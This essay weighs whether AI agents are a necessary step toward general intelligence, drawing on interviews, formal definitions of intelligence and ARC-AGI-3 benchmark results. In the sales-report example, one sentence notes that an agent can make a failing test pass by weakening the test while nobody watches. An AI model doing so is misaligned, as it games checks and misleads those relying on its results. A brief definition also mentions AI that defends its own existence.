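# Are AI agents a necessary step toward general intelligence?

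## What an AI agent is, and what is claimed about it

An AI agent is a computer system that receives a goal, takes an action, observes the result and chooses its next action, repeating these steps until it stops. Most agents now on the market run on language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. People use agents to write software, search the web and operate other programs. Demis Hassabis, the head of the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, has called agents the "path" to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most or all cognitive tasks. He said in Y Combinator's *How to Build the Future*, an interview released on 29 April 2026, that reaching AGI takes "an active system that can actively solve problems for you".

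One of those remarks is about what a general intelligence would have to be like, and the other is about where today's agents are heading. Many researchers accept only one of them.

Hassabis's confidence goes back to DeepMind's early years. In StationLM's transcript, *How to Build the Future* (2026), he recalls that the company worked on agents from the beginning, by which it meant systems that accomplish goals on their own, make active decisions and make plans. DQN, which learned to play Atari video games, and AlphaGo, which beat a world champion at Go, were both agents in this sense. DeepMind chose games because they kept the problem tractable, and the question afterwards was whether the approach would carry over to models of language and of the world. Hassabis thinks it has, at least in part. He sees the "thinking modes" of current language models, which write out intermediate reasoning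 before they answer, as a return of ideas that AlphaGo pioneered.

This argument is based on experience. Hassabis says the need for an active system "was always clear to us", but he gives no argument that a system that only answers questions could never be general.

His main reservation is that agents lack continual learning, meaning lasting improvement from experience after deployment. In his view, they are useful for parts of tasks but adapt poorly to the specific setting they are used in, so nobody can hand them a whole job and leave them unsupervised. He thinks full general intelligence requires solving this. He sees about a 50% chance that one or two big ideas are still missing, and otherwise expects incremental work on existing techniques to be enough. He also finds the models' reasoning erratic. When he plays chess against Gemini, Google's own model, it sometimes considers a move,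 identifies it as a blunder, fails to find a better one and plays it anyway.

In April, Hassabis said that some users were running dozens of agents for about 40 hours. He was not sure he had seen output that justified that much input, though he thought it would come. He said he could now build a prototype of *Theme Park*, which he designed at 17, in half an hour instead of six months, but no one had yet used these tools to make a game that sold ten million copies.

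Some of this is already out of date. Hassabis guessed in the same conversation that AI was perhaps a couple of years from solving one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics. *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that by late November the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude had proved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis. The computer-checked proof ran to 17.4 million lines before Anthropic used Claude to cut it to 76,000. This shows that a large amount of machine work can produce valuable results when a computer can check them. No such check exists for whether a game is any good, so Hassabis's doubt still has some force for work of that kind.

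### From language model to agent

Developers train a language model in two stages, as John Schulman, who led the training work behind ChatGPT, explained to the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel in 2024. In pre-training, they train the model to imitate the content of the web, including websites and code, so that it can generate more text of the same sort. In post-training, they aim for a narrower range of behavior, training the model to act as a helpful assistant and produce output that people like and find useful.

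Such a model, connected only to a text box, is a question-answering system. It takes a query, returns an answer, and does nothing more until the person types again. It may reason for a long time before it answers, but while it reasons it receives no new information and changes nothing outside itself.

An agent needs a scaffold as well. This is the ordinary software around the model that supplies its tools, memory, instructions and loop. The model itself only ever produces text (or, in some systems, images and sound), so the scaffold has to turn some of that text into deeds. In a typical design the loop runs like this:

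1. The scaffold assembles an input for the model: the goal, standing instructions, a description of each available tool, and a record of everything that has happened so far.
2. The model writes a continuation. This contains either a request for an action, such as opening a file or running a command, or a final answer.
3. If it contains a request, the scaffold carries out the action.
4. The scaffold adds the result to the record, error messages included.
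5. The process returns to step 1, unless the model has given its final answer, the run has hit a limit on time or money, or a person has stepped in.

Let *g* be the goal and *h*ₜ the record after *t* steps. The model π picks an action *a*ₜ = π(*g*, *h*ₜ), and the environment returns an observation *o*ₜ. Appending *a*ₜ and *o*ₜ to *h*ₜ gives the new record *h*ₜ₊₁. A question-answering system is the special case that stops after one output and observes nothing.

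π has no time index because, in the usual design, the network's weights (its internal settings) stay the same throughout the run. What the agent finds out during the run is kept in the record and is lost when the run ends, unless the scaffold has saved notes. This is what the lack of continual learning means in practice. Garry Tan, who interviewed Hassabis for Y Combinator, described current workarounds as "duct tape", and Hassabis agreed. He compared the context window, the amount of material a model can take in at once, to human working memory. A window of a million tokens (fragments of words or images) holds only about 20 minutes of live video if the system naively records everything. Even with a perfect record, the system would still have to find the item that matters for the decision at hand.

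For example, suppose an online shop in New York finds that its March sales report leaves out some orders from the evening of the 31st. A programmer pastes the report's code into a question-answering system and asks what is wrong. The model replies that the code probably ends the month a few hours too early, which is a sensible guess from the code it received, and suggests a new line. The programmer puts in the line, runs the report, finds the orders still missing and asks again.

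Now an agent gets the same complaint, along with access to all of the shop's code and a copy of its data. It runs the report and confirms that the orders are missing. It searches for every place where the code handles an order's date and finds that the checkout page records times in Coordinated Universal Time while the report reads them as New York time, so an order placed at 11 p.m. on 31 March counts as an April order. The agent writes a small test that reproduces the fault, changes the report and runs all the tests. The new test passes, but an old one for refunds fails because someone had adjusted the refund code to make up for the same mistake. The agent corrects that too, reruns the tests and, once they all pass, writes a summary and stops.

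The model could be identical in both cases, but with the scaffold it got facts that the programmer had not known to include, and the error message from its first repair led to the second. The loop also adds risks, since an agent can make a failing test pass by weakening the test, and there may be nobody watching when it does.

The question-answering version also contained a loop, which the programmer ran. Someone who thinks a general intelligence need not act can say that the intelligence was in the answers and the programmer only carried them out. The obvious reply is that the programmer also decided what to paste in, what to try and when to give up, and that those decisions are a good part of fixing a program. I expect much of the disagreement to depend on how much of a job like this counts as thinking.

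Today's agents still receive their goals from people. Beren Millidge, the chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, says a self-improving system would have to propose a goal, pursue it, judge the outcome and propose the next goal, and keep doing this for a long time without going wrong. Zhang (张) reports his view in *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, a Chinese account of a panel discussion in September 2026.

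### The necessity, route and interim claims

The necessity claim is that no system can be generally intelligent without actively pursuing tasks. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, holds a version of it because he thinks intelligence comes from learning by acting. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, and software adjusts it to favor those that earned reward. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, reaches the claim from the need to predict the effects of one's actions. Yoshua Bengio, another neural network pioneer, rejects it and proposes building highly capable AI that has no goals of its own.

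Even if every general intelligence must be an agent, it doesn't follow that every agent is generally intelligent or on its way to being so. AlphaGo is an agent by Hassabis's own definition, but it can only play Go.

The route claim is the prediction that today's agents, which are built on language models, will develop into general intelligence. The "so" in Hassabis's remark doesn't justify that prediction. When he talks about DeepMind's history, he uses "agents" for anything that pursues goals, but Tan had asked him about current products. Even if a general intelligence must be active, its design could be quite different from that of today's agents. The field has already had one surprise of this kind, when general-purpose models came out of text prediction rather than game-playing agents. According to Zhang, Charlie O'Neill, who heads model training at the company Baseten, contrasted DeepMind's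 plan to solve intelligence through games with the decision of the OpenAI researcher Alec Radford to predict the next token of large amounts of text.

Hassabis has separate grounds for the route claim. He is fairly sure that the main ingredients of current models will be part of the final architecture, and he cannot see the field discovering in a couple of years that they were a dead end. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, goes further in Big Technology's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, saying that the debate over how far text models can go is over and that "it is going to go to AGI". The Decoder reports that LeCun and Hassabis both dispute this and think language models alone will not be enough. Hassabis can think so and still hold the route claim, as long as the missing pieces can be added to existing models. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus rejects the route claim outright. In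 *Three years on, ChatGPT still isn't what it was cracked up to be*, he writes that AGI is achievable but that large language models will not get us there.

Agents might also lead to general intelligence indirectly, by doing the research that produces a different kind of system. Patel (2025) found this implausible. He argued that people have looked for the algorithm behind general intelligence for most of a century, and that it is odd to expect the answer from an automated researcher that lacks a child's basic ability to learn. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, open since 1859, weakens the part of this argument that rests on long human failure. It weakens the rest less, because a new theory of learning has to be tried out rather than checked like a proof. Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, takes an intermediate position. He expects models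 to become superhuman at the engineering behind AI research within a few years, which will make experiments far easier, but he does not think this will dramatically change the nature of the models.

The interim claim is that today's agents are a temporary product. It can be read in two ways, which have opposite consequences for the route claim.

Jerry Tworek, who led the development of OpenAI's reasoning models, seems to think a different design will replace AI agents. According to Stellar Moments' *Jerry Tworek on Why Static Models Will Never Be AGI* (2026), he left the company because he believes the current approach is limited, with models that are brilliant at what they were trained for but cannot get unstuck when they fail. If he is right, the route claim is false.

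In the other sense, better models will absorb what the scaffold now does. Brockman gave an example in *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* (Thompson, 2026). OpenAI's staff had put a lot of work into written "skills" that showed its models how to do things correctly inside the company. Bu (卜), in *OpenAI总裁：Astra是首个“在10万块GPU上训练的模型”*, reports that these were a "net negative" for the new model Astra, because it found better ways of working than the ones people had written down. Brockman compared the skills to training wheels. In this case the agent becomes more capable without the extra software, as the route claim predicts.

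In Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026), Hassabis calls the coming year of agents "a little bit like a practice run". He is talking about whether society is prepared for more powerful systems, so this is not the interim claim, though it could be mistaken for it. In the same interview, he cites agents as a reason for confidence in the technical path.

Schulman's position is harder to determine. daily.dev's *ChatGPT co-inventor says chat models were never going to get us to AGI*, a summary of online discussion dated 15 September 2026 and revised in October, reports that he has been asking why superhuman chat models have not brought AGI close. It paraphrases his answer as saying that conversational ability and general intelligence are different things, and that scaling up one does not automatically produce the other. I would not rely on the summary heavily, because it quotes none of his words and his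 on-the-record remarks that month have a different emphasis. In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), Schulman says that each new model catches up with people in some areas, and that users then find areas where it has worse judgment or cannot check itself well enough. He says people greet a new model as AGI, but after a month or so it starts to feel dumb. Yet according to Zhang, he also expects AI to surpass top experts at all cognitive work done on a computer in perhaps three to four years, so he hardly seems to think the field is far from AGI. Giving up on chat models would not mean he endorses agents either. Weak judgment and poor self-checking should hurt an agent more than a chatbot, because an agent takes many steps before anyone checks its work.

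The table gives a rough placement. A dash means that the remarks reported here leave the question open.

| | Must a general intelligence act? | Will today's agents develop into one? | Are they interim? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hassabis | Yes | Yes, perhaps with one or two new ideas | – |
| Brockman | – | Yes | Only the scaffold, which better models absorb |
| Schulman | – | Chat models will not; agents unclear | – |
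| Tworek | – | No | Yes, a different design replaces them |
| LeCun | Yes | No | Yes, a different design replaces them |
| Sutton | Yes | No | Yes, a different design replaces them |
| Marcus | – | No | Yes, a different design replaces them |
| Bengio | No | Warns against trying | – |

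## Whether definitions of general intelligence require action

If general intelligence is by definition a property of agents, then agents are necessary for it, and no experiment is needed to show this. The best-known mathematical definition seems to define it this way. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) collected psychologists' definitions, looked for common features, and concluded that intelligence is how well an agent can "achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

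Legg and Hutter considered a mind with no goals. They allowed that it might be intelligent "in an abstract sense", but left it out of their definition because nobody could observe its intelligence and it would have no practical consequences. This is a good reason to measure intelligence through action, but it doesn't show that a system without goals of its own would be unintelligent. Such a system could still be useful if people used its answers.

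### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter turned their sentence into a formula that gives any system π a score, Υ(π):

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E.

The symbols have these meanings:

- π is the system under test. As in the loop described earlier, it is a rule that takes the record so far and returns the next action, possibly with some randomness.
- μ is an environment, a rule that takes the same record and returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The rewards define the goal, so the formula needs no separate symbol for it.
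- V(π, μ) is the total reward that π can expect to collect in μ. The definition admits only environments whose rewards never add up to more than 1, so V also lies between 0 and 1.
- E is the set of all such environments that a computer could simulate, including those that involve chance.
- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on some fixed reference computer.
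- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.

The weights follow Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, most people say 10. A more complicated formula, 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48, fits the same four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth, but 58 would be a wrong answer on an intelligence test. Because simple environments count for more in the score, systems that try simple explanations first score higher on average.

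No program can compute K for every input. If one could, a second program could use it to go through all strings of 0s and 1s in order and print the first one whose complexity exceeds a million bits. The second program would need only the first one plus a few lines of code, perhaps 10,000 bits in all. Yet by the definition of K, no program of a million bits or fewer can print that string, so the first program cannot exist. Running many short programs and seeing what they print gives upper limits for K. But some programs run forever, and no general method can identify all of them, so a shorter description may always turn up later. Legg and Veness (2011) note in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that this makes it hard to build a practical test of intelligence from the definition.

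Suppose the formula covered only three environments, with complexities of 1, 2 and 3 bits and therefore weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The first rewards the right answer to a question, the second contains a fault that shows up only when someone runs a program, and the third is a bargaining game with many rounds. A question-answering system that gives one perfect answer and earns nothing elsewhere scores 1/2 × 1 = 0.5. An agent that earns 0.8 in all three environments scores higher, at 0.8 × 7/8 = 0.7, but one that earns 0.5 in all three scores only 0.4375. An agent equally good at everything would have to earn more than 4/7, or about 0.57, in each environment to outscore the question-answering system.

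This ranking depends heavily on the weights. If a different reference computer made the bargaining game the simplest environment and the question the most complex, the question-answering system would score 0.125, below both agents. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that changing the reference computer can reorder systems. They expect the effect to be minor for very capable systems and simple reference computers, but concede that nobody has found an elegant solution. In *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, Bennett (2025) argues more strongly that the right choice of reference computer can make any software agent optimal. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor behind the weights. Because K is not computable, nobody can calculate how much of the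 total weight belongs to environments that a single answer would solve.

Acting does not in itself raise an agent's score, whatever the weights. An agent that picks its actions at random is always acting, yet it scores lower than any agent that isn't trying to do badly. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion, also scores very low because it can only play chess. Legg and Hutter rank it below a very simple program that keeps a table of which action has earned the most reward after each observation, because the simple program can learn elementary patterns in almost any environment.

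They also use the word "agent" for anything that receives and returns signals, even a program that prints the digits of a number or a person pressing buttons. A person could therefore run the loop by hand for a language model in the bargaining game, much as the programmer did with the sales report. If the person copies faithfully, the model computes the same rule π as it would inside a scaffold and earns the same reward, so the formula gives both arrangements the same score.

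A high score does take skill at choosing actions whose benefits come later. One of the paper's examples is a playground slide. In each round, the system can rest at the bottom for a small reward or climb for none. After a climb, it slides down in the next round whatever it does, and its reward is sixteen times what it would have received for resting in that round. A system that plans two rounds ahead therefore climbs, while one that considers only the next reward stays at the bottom. The score doesn't depend on who starts the loop or keeps it running.

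Scoring systems in environments that respond to them was a choice, since a passive alternative already existed. José Hernández-Orallo's C-Test consists of letter puzzles whose difficulty is graded by a computable relative of Kolmogorov complexity. In one, the test-taker must continue the sequence a, d, g, j, and the answer is m. In 2007 Legg and Hutter knew of no other formal definition of intelligence that had produced a usable test. Their main criticism was that nothing the test-taker does affects what happens next, whereas success in the real world takes "more than an insightful spectator". They also argued that fixed questions can underrate someone who learns quickly but has had little schooling, and that a better test would give feedback after each attempt. Both points seem right to a degree, though the second calls only for feedback, which a tester can give after each question.

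One proposal was to measure machine intelligence by how well a program compresses text, which is mathematically the same task as predicting it. A criticism of this proposal was that a powerful compressor might not easily become a general-purpose AI. Systems trained to predict without acting have since done better than that criticism might have suggested. Language models start out as text predictors, and they gain most of their breadth of ability at that stage.

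### Definitions that list abilities

More recent definitions tend to start from what people can do. *Levels of AGI* (Morris and colleagues, 2023), from Google DeepMind, rates a system on performance, meaning how well it does compared with people, and generality, meaning how wide a range of tasks it does that well. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) gives the thresholds. An Emerging system is comparable to an unskilled person. A Competent one reaches the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an Expert the 90th and a Virtuoso the 99th, while a Superhuman system outperforms everyone. AlphaGo counts as a narrow Virtuoso.

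The framework rates autonomy on a separate scale. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), the framework treats this as a dimension of how people and systems interact, and a system's rating for performance and generality does not depend on autonomy. A system could therefore be an Expert across most cognitive tasks even if people used it only as a tool. The highest level of autonomy is "AI as an Agent", which Import AI (2023) describes as fully autonomous AI. General systems do need some abilities that are very important for agents, such as learning new skills and knowing when to ask a person for clarification. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), physical abilities make a system more general but are not required.

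Google DeepMind's later framework, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), includes more of what an agent needs. It divides cognition into ten faculties. "Generation" covers producing outputs, including text, movements and computer control. "Executive functions" cover planning and other abilities behind goal-directed behavior. Learning is a separate faculty. Evaluators would give the same tasks to the AI and to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, then report the share of people the AI outperforms on each faculty. Burnell and colleagues expect a system with a serious weakness in any faculty to fail at some real tasks that most people can do. The framework does not require a system to find its own tasks or work without supervision.

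This framework, which Legg also co-authored, differs from earlier usage. In 2001 he suggested the term "artificial general intelligence" for a book that described AGI as having, among other things, "autonomous self-control". Some researchers have kept that condition. *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet* (2023) defines AGI as "(semi-)autonomous, adaptive computer systems" with typical human cognitive abilities. A system that only answers questions does not meet that definition, however good its answers are.

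Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, take the ability-based approach furthest. Their standard is a well-educated adult, whom an AGI must at least equal in both the breadth and the quality of its thinking, and they take their list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from a century of data on human mental tests. Ten areas count for 10% each, and a score of 100% means AGI. They scored two OpenAI models:

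| Area | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Vision | 0% | 4% |
| Hearing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

Much stronger models have since replaced both of these, so the scores are more useful for understanding the definition than for judging current AI. Very little of the total depends on action. Planning is worth 1%, and the sample problem is to fit visits to three European cities into 14 days given the available flights, which a system can solve in one reply. Adaptation is worth another 1%, and the example is a card-sorting test in which the test-taker has to infer an unstated rule from being told "right" or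 "wrong". GPT-5 earned the point for planning but not the one for adaptation. Moving a pointer is also worth 1%, and the task is to draw as many circles as possible with a mouse in 20 seconds.

Strictly, an AGI needs all of these points, because it must score 100%. But in each of these tests, the tester sets the task and decides what comes next. Hendrycks and colleagues give separate names to systems that do more on their own. "Self-Sustaining AI" can operate indefinitely, acquire resources and defend its existence, and "Recursive AI" can carry out all AI research and development without human input. They say these systems could arrive before or after AGI. The definition fits co-author Yoshua Bengio's view that highly capable AI need not have goals of its own. Gary Marcus is also a co-author, so people who disagree about much else can share this definition.

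The biggest gap in the table is in storing new long-term memories, where both models scored zero. Hassabis calls this missing ability continual learning. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could score 90% overall and still be badly impaired if the missing 10% were all in this area. They regard long context windows and external search as workarounds that hide the weakness and create an illusion of generality.

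Burnell and colleagues would instead test the whole system, including any built-in tools. They admit this has an odd consequence, like deciding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. The disagreement matters for agents because a scaffold that saves notes between runs might count as memory under one approach but not the other. Testing the whole system is surely better for predicting what it will do in the world, but worse for finding out what the model has learned to do.

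### Learning efficiency and the artificial scientist

A high score on a list of abilities may reflect a system's training more than the system itself, because a developer with enough training data can make a system skilled at almost any given task. To avoid this problem, the AI researcher François Chollet proposed in his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence* to measure how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it knew at the start and how much experience it needed. If two programs play an unfamiliar game equally well, but one needed ten rounds of practice and the other ten million, the first is more intelligent by this standard. In Bennett's summary of Chollet's definition, an AGI would generalize and acquire new skills at least as well as a human.

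Chollet's definition is about learning and doesn't specify where the experience comes from. In his original puzzles, the learner saw a few worked examples of a pattern and had to solve the next case, so there was nothing to explore. In ARC-AGI-3, the interactive test in ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, the learner gets experience from its own moves. Someone who accepts Chollet's definition can therefore think that acting is a good way to learn, or even the only practical way to learn some skills, without making it part of what intelligence means.

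Bennett makes action part of the definition. He treats intelligence as adaptation with limited resources and counts a system as an AGI if it adapts at least as generally as a human scientist. Such an "artificial scientist" must be able to prioritize, plan and perform useful experiments. He thinks this requires autonomy, agency, motives, and the ability to learn cause and effect and to balance exploring against using what it already knows. If AGI means this, agents are necessary for it by definition.

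Part of his case is that software shouldn't be scored by itself, because a program's success also depends on the hardware that runs it and the environment that determines what counts as success. Changing either can turn success into failure, so he thinks claims about the program alone are pointless. He instead compares whole systems, calling A more adaptable than B if A can complete every task that B can, and others besides. This avoids choosing weights but leaves many pairs unranked. In the three-environment case, neither a system that could only answer the question nor an agent that could only handle the other two tasks would rank above the other.

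He also counts efficiency in data and energy as part of intelligence. Legg and Hutter partly agree about data, since a system scores higher on their measure if it learns quickly from what it has seen. But they excluded efficient use of computing resources from their definition, arguing that a rat with human-level abilities would not be more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller.

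The artificial scientist is a demanding standard and a sensible research goal, but as a definition of general intelligence it seems too strict in requiring a system to run its own experiments. A theorist who proposes experiments, leaves colleagues to run them and interprets the results is still a scientist, and few people would say that the theorist lacks general intelligence. Whether an AI could do the theorist's part equally well without ever running an experiment is a separate question that can't be settled by the definition.

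### Whether the agent is the wrong starting point

Gardner and Baulin (2025), in *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?*, think the field should rely much less on the concept of an agent. Their argument starts from the lack of an agreed definition. Broad formal definitions include thermostats and perhaps soap bubbles, while narrower ones depend on notions such as intention, which are hard to measure in a machine. They reserve the word "agential" for fully autonomous systems that produce and maintain themselves, currently only living things. They call systems built on language models "agentic", meaning that these systems only give an impression of autonomy.

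They trace these notions to how people think about people. A language model contains large arrays of numbers and operations on them, and saying that it has "beliefs" or is "planning" adds no mathematical detail. They worry that such language leads researchers to try to build vaguely defined mental states instead of improving the mathematics. Their example is active inference, a theory in which a system explicitly encodes beliefs and preferences and acts to reduce surprise. They say this can be less efficient in practice than reinforcement learning that learns directly what to do. They would rather see research on world models, distributed networks and the computing properties of physical materials, from which intelligence might emerge without anyone designing an agent.

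Legg and Hutter gave the best reply when they wrote that their framework describes only the roles of agent and environment, not how either works. A distributed network or a piece of computing material would qualify as the agent, π, if it received signals and returned some, even if it had no beliefs and did not resemble a person. Reinforcement learning is itself a theory of agents in this thin sense, so the active inference example counts against building human-like mental states into the definition, but not against requiring a loop of action and observation.

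But the reply weakens the necessity claim. If a thermostat is an agent, then "general intelligence requires an agent" excludes almost nothing, and a chatbot meets the requirement as easily as a robot does. Gardner and Baulin are right that people often draw conclusions from the word "agent" that its definition doesn't support. They raise the possibility that intelligence could become general without acting, but they don't show that it can. Much of their evidence is an analysis of the research literature, which is evidence of what researchers discuss but not of which designs would work.

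A stricter sense of action can exclude too much. In *The Start Button Problem*, Calderonio (2025) finds that definitions of AGI generally combine generality with agency, but he questions whether machines can have agency. He imagines an automated car factory that starts work when a person presses a button. When a part is missing, the robots improvise a replacement that no human designed. Calderonio denies that the robots decided to adapt, because they were running a program that someone else had started, whereas a complex organism can receive an input and decline to respond. By this standard, today's agents don't act. If general intelligence requires action in this sense, no machine that waits for a person to start it could qualify, even if it outperformed people at every cognitive task. That seems a good reason to use a weaker sense for capability and keep this one for questions of moral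 responsibility, Calderonio's main concern.

### How much is true by definition

The useful sense lies between these extremes. A general intelligence must be able to choose sensible actions over many steps and change course when the results are not what it expected. Nearly any definition that takes human abilities as its standard implies this, because people do it all the time and many cognitive tasks consist of little else. A system that could recite facts and solve puzzles but could not revise a failed plan would not match people across all cognitive tasks. Some definitions require AGI to match people across only *most* cognitive tasks, and these do not quite guarantee this ability.

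The necessity claim also requires the system to pursue tasks actively. Bennett's definition includes this requirement, as do the definitions that mention autonomy. The definitions from Morris and co-authors and from Hendrycks and co-authors do not, and no fact about machines can show that either kind of definition is wrong. So someone who argues that an AGI must be an agent because that is what "AGI" means has chosen a definition, but has given people who define it differently no reason to change their minds.

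Evidence that the abilities that all the definitions include depend on acting could change minds. A system may not be able to find out what it needs to know by waiting for people to tell it, or learn good judgment from records of what other people did. It may also be good at choosing each step on request but unable to finish a long job. If so, a system that only answered questions would fall short even by the definitions that never mention agents.

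## Acting to gain information

Watching is sometimes not enough to find out what causes what. Suppose the logbook of an old building shows that a bell always rings when a light comes on, and never otherwise. The sound of the bell might switch on the light, or a hidden timer might set off both. Both explanations predict the same entries, so reading more of them would not show which is right. Ringing the bell by hand would, because the light will come on if the bell controls it and stay off if only the timer does.

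Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a person's confidence, shows why the logbook is no use here:

odds after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence | bell controls light) / P(evidence | timer controls both)

For logbook entries the fraction is always 1, so the odds never change. When someone rings the bell by hand, one of the two probabilities is 1 and the other is 0, so a single trial settles the question. In causal notation, do(bell) marks an intervention, meaning that someone rings the bell instead of waiting for its usual cause. P(light | bell) is 1 on both accounts, but P(light | do(bell)) is 1 on one and 0 on the other.

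Whoever wants the answer doesn't have to make the intervention themselves. A bird might land on the bell, or an earlier watchman might have rung it and written down what happened, and then anyone could learn the answer by reading. Someone using a question-answering system could also ring the bell if the system suggests it, then type in the result. A system that only reads can't learn the answer unless someone has done the relevant experiment and recorded it.

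### How much an action can teach

Expected information gain measures how much an action should reduce uncertainty, on average, before anyone knows how it will turn out. Let θ be the unknown fact, *a* the action and *o* its result:

EIG(*a*) = H(θ) − Σ P(*o* | *a*) × H(θ | *o*, *a*), summed over every possible result *o*.

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, and equals −Σ P(θ) log₂ P(θ). It is one bit for two equally likely possibilities and zero for a certainty. At even odds, ringing the bell reduces the uncertainty from one bit to zero whatever the result, so its expected gain is one bit. Another logbook entry has an expected gain of zero. For someone already 90% sure that the timer controls both, ringing the bell has an expected gain of only 0.47 bits, because the result will probably be the one they expect.

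By this measure, looking also counts as an action. The agent that repaired the sales report gained information by opening files, which changed nothing in the shop's system. It intervened only when it edited the code and reran the tests.

Gaining information can conflict with using what one already knows. Suppose an evening's light is worth $10 to someone, and a lantern provides it for $4, for a net gain of $6. Ringing the bell is free, and there is an even chance that it controls the light, so ringing gains either $10 or nothing. The person can try only one of them each evening. For a single evening, the lantern is better, since ringing gains $5 on average. For two evenings, it is better to ring first. If the bell works, the person can ring it again and gain $20 in total. If it fails, they can use the lantern on the second evening and gain $6. The average is $13, compared with $12 for using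 the lantern twice. Ringing the bell provides one bit of information in both cases, but that information has practical value only if there is another evening in which to use it.

### ARC-AGI-3

The web already contains the results of a huge number of experiments, so a fair test of whether a system can gain information for itself needs situations that nobody has written about. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes an attempt to build them. The foundation, which Chollet co-founded, made 135 small video games, published 25 of them, and holds back the rest for testing.

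The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colors. Depending on the game, it can press up to five keys, undo a move or select a cell, and nothing moves until the player acts. Nobody tells the player what the keys do, what the shapes represent or what counts as winning. The games rely on basic notions such as objects, symmetry, gravity and things that pursue goals, and they contain no letters, numbers or familiar symbols. An easy opening level lets the player discover the basics, and later levels combine what it has learned. The designers aimed to make every level, apart from some opening ones, solvable by random play no more than once in 10,000 tries.

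The scoring penalizes wasted moves. If the human baseline for a level is *h* actions and the system takes *a*, its score for that level is

S = min(1.15, *h*/*a*)².

A system that takes twice as many actions as the baseline therefore gets 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Reasoning and calls to internal tools don't count as actions, so the system can think for any length of time between actions without lowering its score. Later levels carry more weight. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the score and the last 5/15, and no game's score can exceed the weighted share of levels completed. A system that finishes the first three levels at the human baseline and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40%. If it takes twice as many actions on those levels, it scores 10%. The final result is the average over all games.

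To set the baseline, the foundation tested 486 members of the public on 414 candidate games at a center in San Francisco. Ten people tried each game for the first time, without instructions, and the foundation considered only games that at least two of them finished. The baseline for a level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. When the foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games, it means that some people solved each game. A typical person would not score 100%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the gameplay logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

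When the test came out in March 2026, the best language models scored below 1%. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 led with 0.50%, followed by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview with 0.40%, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with 0.20% and xAI's Grok-4.20 with 0.10%. These averages mean that the models rarely got past the opening levels. Squaring does not explain scores this low, because the foundation stops a run at five times the human median number of actions on a level, so a system that completes a level earns about 4% or more on that level. Finishing only the first of five levels at the human baseline would earn 6.7% for that game.

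A much simpler program had done better in a 2025 preview competition, although on only three hidden games. The winner, StochasticGoose from Tufa Labs, scored 12.58% with a small image-processing network that learned during play which actions would change the screen. It and the runner-up searched for a win by trying as many actions as they could. This was a crude way to gain information, but the language models of early 2026 gained very little from their moves, despite having far more knowledge of the world.

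### How the scores rose

GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, reached 7.8%. OpenAI found that the model did poorly partly because it lost information it had already obtained. The foundation's software discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again from a list of past moves and brief notes. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the software also dropped the oldest moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized old material instead of deleting it, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text.

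According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet considers changes of this kind fair if they are general settings open to every user, but not if they are software made specially for the benchmark.

The largest jump came in September. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that OpenAI's new model scored 62.7%, at a cost of about $26,000, with the standard setup, in which the model chooses which notes to carry forward. With an adapter that preserved its hidden reasoning between requests and summarized long histories, it scored 99.9% for about $19,000. These were the best results under each setup, but the model was set to reason by different amounts. When both setups used the "high" reasoning setting, the scores were 54.8% and 99.9%.

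News reports often compare Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, which corrects the outlet's earlier coverage, notes that GPT-5.6 Sol used the standard setup. On a like-for-like basis, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large gain for two months.

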